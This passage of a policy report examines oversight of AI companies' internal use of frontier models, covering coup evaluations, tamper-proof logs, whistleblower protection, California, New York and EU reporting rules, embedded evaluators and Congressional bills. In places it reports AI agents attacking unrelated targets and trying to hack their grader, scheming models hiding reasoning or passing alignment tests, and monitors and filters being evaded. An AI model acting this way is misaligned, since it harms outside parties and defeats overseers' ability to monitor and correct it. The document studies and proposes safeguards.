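*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) describes a benchmark that covers coups more directly, with 12 basic prompts about military coups and another 12 about eroding democracy. The prompts help measure how easily an attacker can get past a model's safeguards. Twelve is a small number for such a broad subject, and testing whether a model refuses does not assess the risk from a version that someone has retrained to comply.

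A model's ability to help with a coup is harder to test because nobody can run a controlled experiment on one. Researchers can test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon by comparing how well two groups do at related laboratory tasks, one with the model and one without. For a coup, they would probably have to test the relevant abilities separately, such as hacking, persuasion and running a large organisation with very few people. Developers already test hacking, and they could test the last ability by measuring how many employees a department needs as agents take over its work.

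No developer seems to have published a coup evaluation that covers all of this, or a threshold that would trigger safeguards. Until one does, refusal tests are worth running on internal models, including the versions that executives use. A company shouldn't treat a good result as evidence that a coup is impossible.

### Logs and approvals that leaders can't override

Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs as part of a developer's security. A log can constrain the company's leaders only if they can't have it deleted. The company could store copies with an outside body and require people from several departments to approve any interruption to the logging. The outside body would also get an automatic alert if the records stopped arriving.

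Logging internal model use makes misuse harder to hide, though it doesn't prevent it. Reviewers can't read everything, so they should start with the rare actions that matter most here: retraining a model, removing its refusals, changing a monitor, or giving one person a large amount of computing power for an undisclosed project.

For these actions, the company could also require several people's approval. Choosing an approver at random works well against a malicious engineer but less well against a chief executive, who can dismiss whoever is chosen. If each of three approvers has a 30% chance of giving in to an improper request and they decide independently, the chance that all three give in is 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If one threat from the chief executive frightens all three, that chance could be close to 30%. At least one approver should therefore be someone the chief executive can't dismiss,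 such as a member of an independent oversight board.

Anthropic recommends internal controls that even the chief executive can't get around. This is the right standard, but it is difficult to meet because every computer system has administrators who could override its controls, and most of them have a boss who could tell them to.

### Sharing access to the strongest models

Davidson and colleagues also propose sharing frontier capabilities with several independent parties. If government bodies, outside researchers and other companies can use a model of similar strength, a small group can't rely on being the only one with expert help. The other parties can also look for weaknesses the group might exploit and fix them first.

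Giving several institutions access to an unreleased model conflicts with the advice to give a dangerous model to as few people as possible. The conflict is smaller if the institutions can send requests to the model through a monitored connection but very few people, inside or outside the company, can retrain it or copy its weights.

Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to selected partners was a limited and delayed version of this kind of sharing. Sharing also needs to include information as well as access. A legislature that knows an unreleased model exists, and roughly what it can do, can ask questions about it even if nobody there can use it.

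### Whistleblower protection

Employees are often the first to learn that a leader is doing something wrong, but leaders have ways to keep them quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the public learned of it.

California's Senate Bill 53 forbids AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting serious dangers to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share the report with that person. This exception is one of the few existing rules that account for possible wrongdoing by a company's leaders.

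The protection covers only employees whose work involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may leave out an engineer who notices something odd in the training data. The law also defines catastrophic risk mainly in terms of mass casualties or at least a billion dollars of damage from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a report that a chief executive had given a model a hidden loyalty might not qualify.

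Developers could partly close this gap by banning hidden loyalties in their safety frameworks. The law also protects employees who report violations of it, such as a large developer breaking its own framework. A covered employee who reported a hidden loyalty would then have a stronger claim to protection.

Whistleblowing depends on employees seeing something worth reporting, and fewer will as AI agents take over more of the work. Companies could have agents report attempts to misuse them, but those reports would have to go somewhere that a leader suspected of misuse doesn't control.

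### Whether the danger is too speculative

No one has used an AI model to seize a state, and the most alarming scenarios require several future capabilities at once. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee (2026) partly accepts this objection. He argues that a hidden loyalty could cause a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, one of which is that the person behind it can train the model to be loyal. He also thinks defenders have structural advantages but still have work to do.

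The best reply is that a chief executive gives up little by agreeing to outside logs today, because no model yet offers a realistic chance of seizing power. Once one does, the people who control it will have more reason to refuse and may be harder to overrule. Companies that distrust each other also have a reason to agree early, before anyone knows which will be ahead.

Many of the safeguards are useful even if no executive attempts a coup. Signed weights and records of training data, for example, also protect against spies and misaligned models. The objection that a coup is unlikely is more convincing against measures that carry large risks of their own, such as giving many institutions access to a model that can find software flaws.

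### Who decides what is illegitimate

Gaining power is often legitimate. Candidates win elections, companies win customers, and governments sometimes use emergency powers lawfully. A model that refused all such help would be useless to many people, and a vague rule would let the model's developer decide which political causes deserve help.

Models also seem to judge requests for help taking power inconsistently. Martorell and colleagues found that models were somewhat more likely to help non-US users take power from US targets than to help US users take power from non-US targets. The differences in refusal rates were small, but they show why developers shouldn't rely on a model's own judgment about whether to help.

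Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to consider how someone is gaining power, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. These questions settle the cases that matter most for internal deployment, though not every dispute over emergency powers. An executive who secretly trains a model to serve personal interests fails on all three counts, and so does an official who wants help ignoring an election result.

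When it is unclear whether a request would help someone take control of a government, an internal model could pause and refer it to a group that includes people from outside the company, instead of refusing. This would be slow, but few employees would need help with such requests urgently.

### When the government wants the power

Several proposals rely on governments to restrain companies. However, a head of state already commands an army and may want a loyal model more than any chief executive does, so giving officials access to unreleased models could make a coup easier. A government could also order a company to remove a model's refusals and forbid its staff to discuss the order.

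Davidson and colleagues' argument about insiders using AI to gain power applies to heads of state as much as to company leaders. They recommend that governments set rules for their own use of advanced AI and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's AI can't compromise every system. They also want more oversight of AI projects, which is safest if no single branch of government controls all of it.

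These measures would do little in a country where the courts and the legislature already obey the head of state. Where those institutions are still independent, a company that shares information about its strongest models should include recipients whom the head of government cannot dismiss. If officials sit on an oversight board, some of them should answer to the legislature.

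## Reports to regulators on internal use

Legislatures and regulators need to know which models a company is running internally before they can ask about them or inspect them. Supporters of reporting therefore want governments to get this information first and decide on stricter rules afterwards. Charnock and colleagues think transparency about internal models is probably a prerequisite for effective policy.

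When a company releases a model, governments can learn about it without the company's help, through customer complaints, researchers' published tests and journalists' investigations. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that a model that only staff use produces none of these.

Reporting is also among the mildest requirements a government can impose, since the company can keep using the model while it writes the report. This makes reporting laws easier to pass, but a report alone doesn't stop a company from using a model internally.

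### California

Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Its rules on internal use apply to large frontier developers, which are companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

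AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Developers must publish a report before they deploy a new model, so this duty doesn't apply while only their staff use it.

Other clauses do cover internal use. A developer's published framework must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

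The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and reports to the office in writing. Read literally, this clause covers only assessments the company has made, and how often it makes them depends on its framework, which it writes itself. A company that assessed internal use once a year might have nothing new to summarise in the other three quarters.

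The law exempts the summaries from public records requests and requires the office to show them only to staff who need them. An earlier draft, from August 2025, was more open and included a provision on publishing internal-use assessments (Stanford Law School, 2025). From 2027, the office must report to the legislature every year on safety incidents, but the law doesn't require it to report on the summaries.

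A company that fails to send a summary, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company the law covers.

### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

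The amended text from the New York State Senate has almost the same clauses on internal use as California's law, including the confidential summaries every three months, but it gives the regulator more power. A developer that wants a different schedule needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office may also pass the summaries to other government bodies. California's law expressly allows incident reports and employees' reports to be shared this way but has no such provision for the summaries.

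Large developers must also register with the New York office and renew every two years. The office can write further rules, so it could probably require a standard form for the summaries without a new law. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, but that would include a model that staff in the company's New York office use.

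Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The EU code

The European Commission published its voluntary Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, and the legal duties it helps companies meet took effect on 2 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is stricter than the state laws in one respect, because companies that sign it agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. They also agree to run quick tests throughout a model's life at points they choose in advance, such as when more users get access.

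Signatories send the EU's AI Office a Model Report. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must outline how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. For the most capable models on the market, the company normally updates the report at least every six months. It must do so sooner if a change in the model's abilities, tools or use seriously undermines the argument that the risks are acceptable.

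The main weakness is that the first report is due only when the model goes on the market. Until then, the AI Office mostly has to rely on the company's framework, which describes general procedures. Anthropic's Model 2, which the company doesn't plan to release, might never need a report of its own, though it might still appear in the reports on released models that it helped develop.

### Three gaps in these rules

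In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (January 2026), Kwon and Casper find that the rules have unclear scope, rely on assessments at particular points in time, and leave regulators knowing much less than developers.

The scope is unclear partly because neither state law defines "extensively". The word could refer to how many people use a model, how long they have used it or how much the company depends on it. Twenty people testing a model for a day is probably not extensive use, and access for the whole staff surely is. If 200 researchers use the model, a company could argue either way. New York's office could probably settle this with a rule, for example by counting any use in training or research that lasts more than a week as extensive.

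Assessments at fixed times work badly because internal models keep changing. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March the system may be much more capable, even though the company considered each change too small to report. Staff may also have turned one assessed model into several versions that nobody has assessed separately.

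A model's whole period of internal use can fall between two quarterly summaries. If Anthropic had sent California a summary on 23 February 2026, the day before its staff got Mythos Preview, the next would have been due on 23 May, 46 days after the company announced the model.

The last gap, and the hardest to close, is that regulators get summaries without the test results or logs behind them and have no independent way to check what a company tells them. Some governments can demand documents, and others may gain that power under proposed laws, but officials have to know what to ask for. Officials will learn from New York's registration system which companies to ask, but not which models those companies are running. Requiring each summary to list the company's internal models would be an easy improvement.

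### Apollo's reading of the EU AI Act

The gap in Europe may be smaller than it looks. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that the EU AI Act, the binding law behind the code, can be read as already covering most internal deployment.

Apollo gives four arguments for this conclusion. First, the act applies to companies that put an AI system into service in the EU, which can include supplying it for their own use. Second, a developer's use of a system in its own business could count as placing it on the EU market. Third, developers or staff based in the EU who use the system could count as its "deployers". Fourth, the act covers a system outside the EU if people use its output in the EU, so an engineer in Dublin who works with code from an unreleased model in San Francisco might bring that model under the act.

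One objection is that the clause on which providers the act covers mentions putting AI systems into service, but refers to general-purpose models only when they are placed on the market. Apollo replies that, under one of the act's explanatory recitals, a model counts as on the market once the company builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Internal models usually become part of such a system because they need tools and permissions to be useful.

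The act also exempts AI that a company develops and uses only for scientific research. Apollo thinks this exemption is narrow and might cover a model that simulates how a fruit fly walks, but not one that helps build the company's next product. Research and testing before any deployment are exempt too, although nobody has defined exactly where that stage ends.

The code requires a Model Report by the time a model goes on the market, so if Apollo is right, the report on an internal model could be due the day staff start using it. Apollo accepts that the question remains open. A company could reasonably object that giving a tool to its own engineers isn't what most people mean by putting it on the market. The Commission could remove much of the doubt by publishing its own interpretation.

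### Means, motive and opportunity

The state laws don't specify what a summary has to contain, so a company can submit a report on time and still leave out important information. In April 2026, Delaney and colleagues proposed a single reporting standard that companies could use in California, New York and the EU. Whenever a company deployed a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would have to write an internal-use risk report arguing that the deployment was safe.

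The report covers threats from AI that misbehaves on its own and from insiders. The company assesses the means, motive and opportunity of each.

For an AI system acting on its own, the means are abilities such as hacking or hiding its actions. Evidence of a motive could come from alignment tests and past incidents. Opportunity depends on the system's permissions and on how closely the company monitors it. For an insider, the means include the expertise the model provides. Background checks and past security violations give some evidence about motive, and opportunity depends on what kind of access each employee has.

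Separating means, motive and opportunity helps a regulator see why a risk has changed. Further training mostly affects means and motive, while new permissions increase opportunity. Anthropic attributed the extra risk from Mythos Preview to means and opportunity, which a single overall rating would not have shown.

As an illustration, suppose 12 safety testers at a company use a helpful-only model, and the company is assessing the threat that an insider uses it to plan a cyberattack. The entry might look like this:

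| Factor | Evidence | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Means | The model refuses nothing. It completed 14 of 20 hacking tasks that take an expert about a day. | High |
| Motive | All 12 testers passed background checks. The security team investigated one warning and found an innocent explanation. | Probably low, but uncertain |
| Opportunity | The model runs on an isolated network, and a second person reviews the logs every day. Three administrators can switch off the logs. | Low for testers, moderate for administrators |

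The company might conclude that the testers can continue, but that within two weeks it must require a second person's approval before an administrator can switch off the logs. It would also list changes that require a new report, such as connecting the model to the internet. A regulator who read this entry could ask about the three administrators, but wouldn't have known to ask if the company had written only that it had "appropriate access controls".

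Motive is usually the hardest factor to assess. A background check can't identify an employee who will accept a bribe next year, and a scheming model would try to look harmless in alignment tests. Regulators should therefore trust a report more if it relies on limited opportunity than if it relies on a lack of motive.

The length of the report would depend on how much had changed. According to Charnock and colleagues, Delaney and colleagues want a comprehensive report after a major jump in capability, while a quarterly report on a largely unchanged system could mostly reaffirm the earlier argument. Charnock and colleagues propose a similar schedule, with a report every 90 days or after any significant change, whichever comes first. Under their proposal, companies would also report every new privileged task, even if the existing safety case covers it. They concede that important changes may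 be so frequent that companies rush their reports.

### What to tell the public and what to tell regulators

Charnock and colleagues group the information that companies should disclose into four categories. The table gives two of their sample disclosures for each category and shows roughly how they would divide the information between the public and trusted recipients, such as regulators and independent evaluators.

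| Category | Sample disclosures | Public summary | Confidential detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models are related to public ones; what share of the computing power for running models inside the company goes to internal models | Model family, after a short delay; rough figures on computing power | Exact computing figures |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews | General kinds of work, such as coding | Where in the training process models work, and how independently |
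| Safety mitigations | Which safeguards are in place; how the company has tried to defeat them | General or redacted descriptions | How monitors work, and their weaknesses |
| Governance | Which uses the company prohibits; who has access | General rules and procedures for staff | Which employees have access; details of audits |

The paper recommends that companies start with four disclosures if they find the full list too burdensome. These are the behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond to them, how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones, which safeguards are in place, and what proportion of training changes a person reviews. The last is probably the most informative, because it is a number regulators can track over time. If it fell from 60% to 10% in a year, they would know that people were becoming less aware of how the company trains its models.

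Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate, regular report over a new section in the system cards that companies publish with released models. A system card might leave out research that didn't contribute to the model it describes.

The proposal only suggests which information should be public and which confidential, and it would let developers decide what to publish until the risks of disclosure are better understood. This is a significant weakness, because a company can find reasons to keep embarrassing information confidential.

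### A system card before staff get access

A regulator could also learn about a new model on the first day of internal use, instead of up to three months later. Stix and colleagues want staff to receive a system card with a new model. The card would have to exist before internal deployment began, so the oversight board could send it to the regulator the same day with very little extra work.

A system card written this early can only describe what the tests found, so the company would still need to report any problems that staff and monitors discovered later. The card is best used as a starting point for the regular reports, which could then focus on what had changed.

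### Whether disclosure does more harm than good

Developers have legitimate reasons to worry about these reports. Details about computing power could reveal that a company has started training a new model months before its release, and a description of how staff use a model could give competitors ideas.

Sending the details only to regulators solves most of this problem. Companies also already publish some information about their internal use. For example, Anthropic has disclosed that its staff estimated an average fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview, and OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents.

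Disclosure could also encourage a race. If one company announced that it had moved half its computing power to automated research, its rivals might feel they had to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only rough figures, and keeping information confidential when even rough figures might provoke competitors. But secrecy can also encourage a race, since companies that don't know what their rivals are doing may assume the worst.

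The most serious risk is that a report helps an attacker. A detailed account of a company's monitors would be useful to a hacker, a dishonest employee or a misaligned model. The model might not need to steal the account, because a public report could end up in its training data. Charnock and colleagues therefore distinguish between alignment methods, which a company can usually describe safely, and specific safeguards, which it should describe in detail only through secure channels.

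Sharing details with the right people can also strengthen the safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their filters. The testers found ways around the filters, and the companies used the results to improve them.

However, confidential reports create a new target for foreign spies, because the office that receives them will hold descriptions of several companies' unreleased models and their weaknesses. The state laws reduce this danger by requiring only summaries, but summaries are less useful for checking a company's claims. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the most sensitive evidence at the company and let officials read it there.

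Reporting requirements may discourage companies from looking for problems they would then have to disclose. Keeping reports confidential helps a little, but a company may fear its regulator more than it fears the public. Regulators could reduce this risk by being much more lenient about problems a company finds and reports itself than about problems it failed to look for.

On balance, these risks are a good reason not to publish everything, but a weak reason not to tell regulators which models are running, what they do and who can use them.

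### Making SB 53 work

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's law, defends the law's basic approach. Companies know their models best, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. This should produce evidence for later laws without committing the state too early to rules that may not work. Several contributors have since changed jobs, and two now work at Anthropic and the Office of Emergency Services.

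The report argues that early decisions will shape for years how California manages AI risks, including decisions about which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. It recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement.

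So far, the state has mostly trusted companies' reports on internal use rather than verifying them. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead regulators, because their reports create a written record that someone can later use against them. That record deters false reports only if the truth eventually comes out, which is much less likely with a model that never leaves the company. The ban on false statements also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so it wouldn't punish an honest mistake like the one Anthropic might have made about its bioweapon filters.

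California may go further. In November 2026, state officials recommended independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment, and more transparency about automated AI research, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Until the legislature enacts these recommendations, an official who doubts a company's summary can ask questions but has no power under SB 53 to send someone to test the model.

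## Outside evaluators on site and government power to stop internal use

A company that reports on its own models chooses what to include, so people who think reporting is not enough want outsiders to work inside the company and look for themselves. Many of them also want the government to be able to stop internal use if the outsiders find something dangerous enough.

The idea became prominent in September 2026, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei also wanted companies to slow down, and considered evaluators the key to verifying that they had.

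The Hugging Face break-in was part of the motive. According to Amodei, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. That forecast is speculative. The break-in is a better argument for putting evaluators on site, because OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model, and so even an honest report would probably not have warned a regulator.

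### What an employee's access includes

Amodei committed Anthropic to the proposal without waiting for other companies. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving this access. The company was also working with the biological-risk specialist SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face.

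Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys it, and talk directly to staff. To follow those decisions, evaluators would probably need to read internal documents and attend at least some of the meetings where managers decide.

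This is a big improvement on METR's earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage report, which relied mainly on the company's answers. An evaluator with access to the logs could have found that the bioweapon filters weren't running by checking a few contractors' conversations.

Evaluators don't need all the permissions that a company's employees have. To assess a monitor, they need to read its records and try to get past it, but they don't need to be able to switch it off. Whether they need access to the model's weights is a harder question. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, says reproducing a test may require it. But letting more people copy the weights increases the risk of theft, so it's safer to let evaluators run their tests on the company's own computers.

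Solaiman also warns that evaluators who test only the model may miss the effect of the software that connects it to its tools, since better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Evaluators assessing internal use should therefore test agents with the same tools and permissions that staff give them.

Six evaluators can't watch everything. If each read 50 transcripts a day, together they would read 1,500 in a five-day week. This is 30 times as many as Anthropic's own staff read, but only about 1.5% of those its monitors flag. Evaluators would probably do better to spend most of their time checking whether the monitors work and how managers respond to them.

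### What evaluators may publish

METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories the two organizations defined in advance, but Anthropic decides what falls into those categories.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examined how much AI speeds up the company's research, one of the most important questions about internal use. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster.

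The explanation is reasonable, because competitors can use evidence of how AI speeds up research to speed up their own. But it also gives companies their best excuse for withholding evidence on the subject where outsiders need it most.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted the report and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment. METR acknowledges that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have reached a different conclusion from the same material. One remedy would be to send the unredacted report to a regulator. California already keeps companies' summaries of internal risks out of public records, so it could probably treat an evaluator's report the same way.

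### OpenAI's narrower arrangement

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that the company would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall well short of employee-level access. Each organisation gets some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what its assessment needs.

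Apollo's assessment is especially relevant to internal deployment. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether its models might covertly work against their developers. Apollo will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert the company's intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke them to do so.
- They have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

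The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about detection, because if models can hide their reasoning, they may have misbehaved without being caught, even if their record is clean.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run. This is a serious limitation because the Hugging Face break-in happened outside the work that OpenAI had chosen to monitor, and evaluators who can look only at work OpenAI selects could miss a similar break-in.

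Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its analysis of what happens inside models to make them safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well be useful, but it does little to inform outsiders.

OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what staff tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a monitor was off for a week, for example, Apollo could perhaps establish this from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm what staff said, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

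The rule stops Apollo from publishing rumours. But logs don't record some important facts, such as why a manager approved a model after a bad test result. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. He hopes the pilot will lead to something closer to Altman's pledge.

### Who pays and who can end the arrangement

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it but admits that pooled or government funding would be better. With pooled funding, developers could pay into a common fund and a separate body could choose the evaluators. American national banks already do something similar by paying fees to the federal agency that employs their examiners, so an examiner who criticises a bank doesn't risk losing a client.

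Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it benefits when they trust the technology. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company they evaluate, but Accenture would still have this broader interest.

Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report what they find. It aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support these evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

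In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can restrain Anthropic at all. Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

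Few people know how to evaluate frontier models, and many of them know each other, so it would be hard to find a team with no such ties. Using several evaluators with different backgrounds, as both companies now do, partly addresses this problem. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Anthropic could end METR's access whenever it was willing to accept the bad publicity. A law requiring access would remove that option.

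Legal authority isn't enough if nobody uses it. Federal Reserve supervisors had identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023, but they hadn't made the bank fix them in time. Evaluators who discover that an internal model is dangerous need someone who is able and willing to order the company to stop using it.

### Amodei's principles for legislation

On 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for a US law that would require embedded evaluators and give the government power to stop internal use of frontier models. Amodei warned in the essay that big tech companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

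Developers would have to complete a risk assessment covering alignment, monitoring and security each time they began training a new frontier model or deploying one internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly. Government agencies or third parties they license would have to test frontier models, and the government could then block training, internal deployment or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei would add a waiting period before a much more capable model could help improve its successors.

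Under these rules, Anthropic would have had to complete one risk assessment of Mythos Preview when training began and another when internal deployment began, instead of publishing one six weeks after that deployment began. The first would have had to rely on forecasts because there was no finished model to test.

The word "new" leaves a loophole, because a company could keep retraining the same model and giving it more permissions, then argue that it never deploys a new one. Kwon and Casper found much the same problem in existing rules. A law could avoid it by also requiring an assessment after major training or a large increase in permissions.

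Amodei wants decisions to block a model to follow a well-defined administrative process, so that they aren't arbitrary or secret. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports giving the government this power but thinks contested judgments are unavoidable given the current science of risk assessment. Lifland still prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work in the public interest.

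Stopping internal use is also harder in practice than stopping a release. Staff may already be using the model, so officials would have to act within days. An order would need to specify which uses could continue, such as safety testing.

After ordering a company to stop using a model internally, officials would have to check that it had obeyed. Only people inside the company would notice if its researchers quietly kept using the model, whereas customers would notice if the company released it. Embedded evaluators could check the logs every day. Without them or some other form of inspection, officials would have to rely largely on the company's honesty.

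For example, a law could let an agency suspend a model's internal use for 14 days based on evidence from embedded evaluators. During the suspension, a named safety team could continue testing the model on an isolated network. To extend the suspension, the agency would have to give written reasons and hear the company's objections. Such a law would let the agency act quickly enough to be useful while limiting the damage from a mistaken order.

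### What changed after June

In June 2026, Amodei had asked for considerably less in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It proposed mandatory third-party testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or deter deployment of a model that posed unacceptable risks, but the proposal didn't mention internal use. Amodei compared this power to a regulator's ability to keep an unsafe aircraft out of service.

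The framework that Amodei's company published with the essay would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It would cover those models only if their developer had more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research and development spending.

If "deployment" in the June proposal meant release, the government could have stopped a company from selling a model that a tester judged dangerous because it could automate AI research. The company's own researchers could still have used the model to automate that research. The November principles close this gap by explicitly naming internal deployment.

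In between, Politico obtained a confidential draft of Anthropic's legislative proposal. The draft would have let the government block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A numerical threshold protects companies from arbitrary orders but is difficult to apply to internal research. If a model corrupts the training of its successor, the damage may come a year later and through a different model, so officials could struggle to show in advance that it would exceed $1 billion. The November standard of an "unacceptable risk to the public" is easier to apply to such a case, but much vaguer.

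### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ much more in how they treat internal use.

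| Provision | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Adam Schiff | Lori Trahan |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Requirement before internal use | Government testing | None from the licensing rule, which applies to release | No binding federal safety standard |
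| Automated AI research | The regulator could limit growth in capabilities and require human oversight | No direct limit | No direct limit |

SAFE is the only one of the three that clearly covers internal use. Government evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment, and models would have to meet government safety standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

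Hashim and colleagues say the Commerce Secretary's ordinary power is to block a release. The bill also provides for emergency halting orders, which could presumably cover internal use, but it would be better to give the Secretary the power to stop internal use explicitly.

MONITOR would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This could prolong internal use, because staff could keep working with a model while the company waited for approval. A company might never need to apply for approval for a model it keeps for its own staff, such as Anthropic's Model 2. The power to block dangerous models might still cover such a model, depending on the law's definitions.

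The same is true of FRONTIER, the least prescriptive of the three. Independent organisations would evaluate models, but without binding federal standards, a company could disagree with them about how safe an internal model needs to be.

SAFE's biggest weakness is its timetable. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. A developer that released a major model every 110 days would release about five in that time. Until the evaluators arrived, officials could stop a dangerous model but would depend on companies, whistleblowers or voluntary evaluators to tell them about it.

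None of the bills is law, and SAFE is the only one with a Republican sponsor. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of a vote, but Stanton reports that the White House may be unreceptive.

### Access in return for government support

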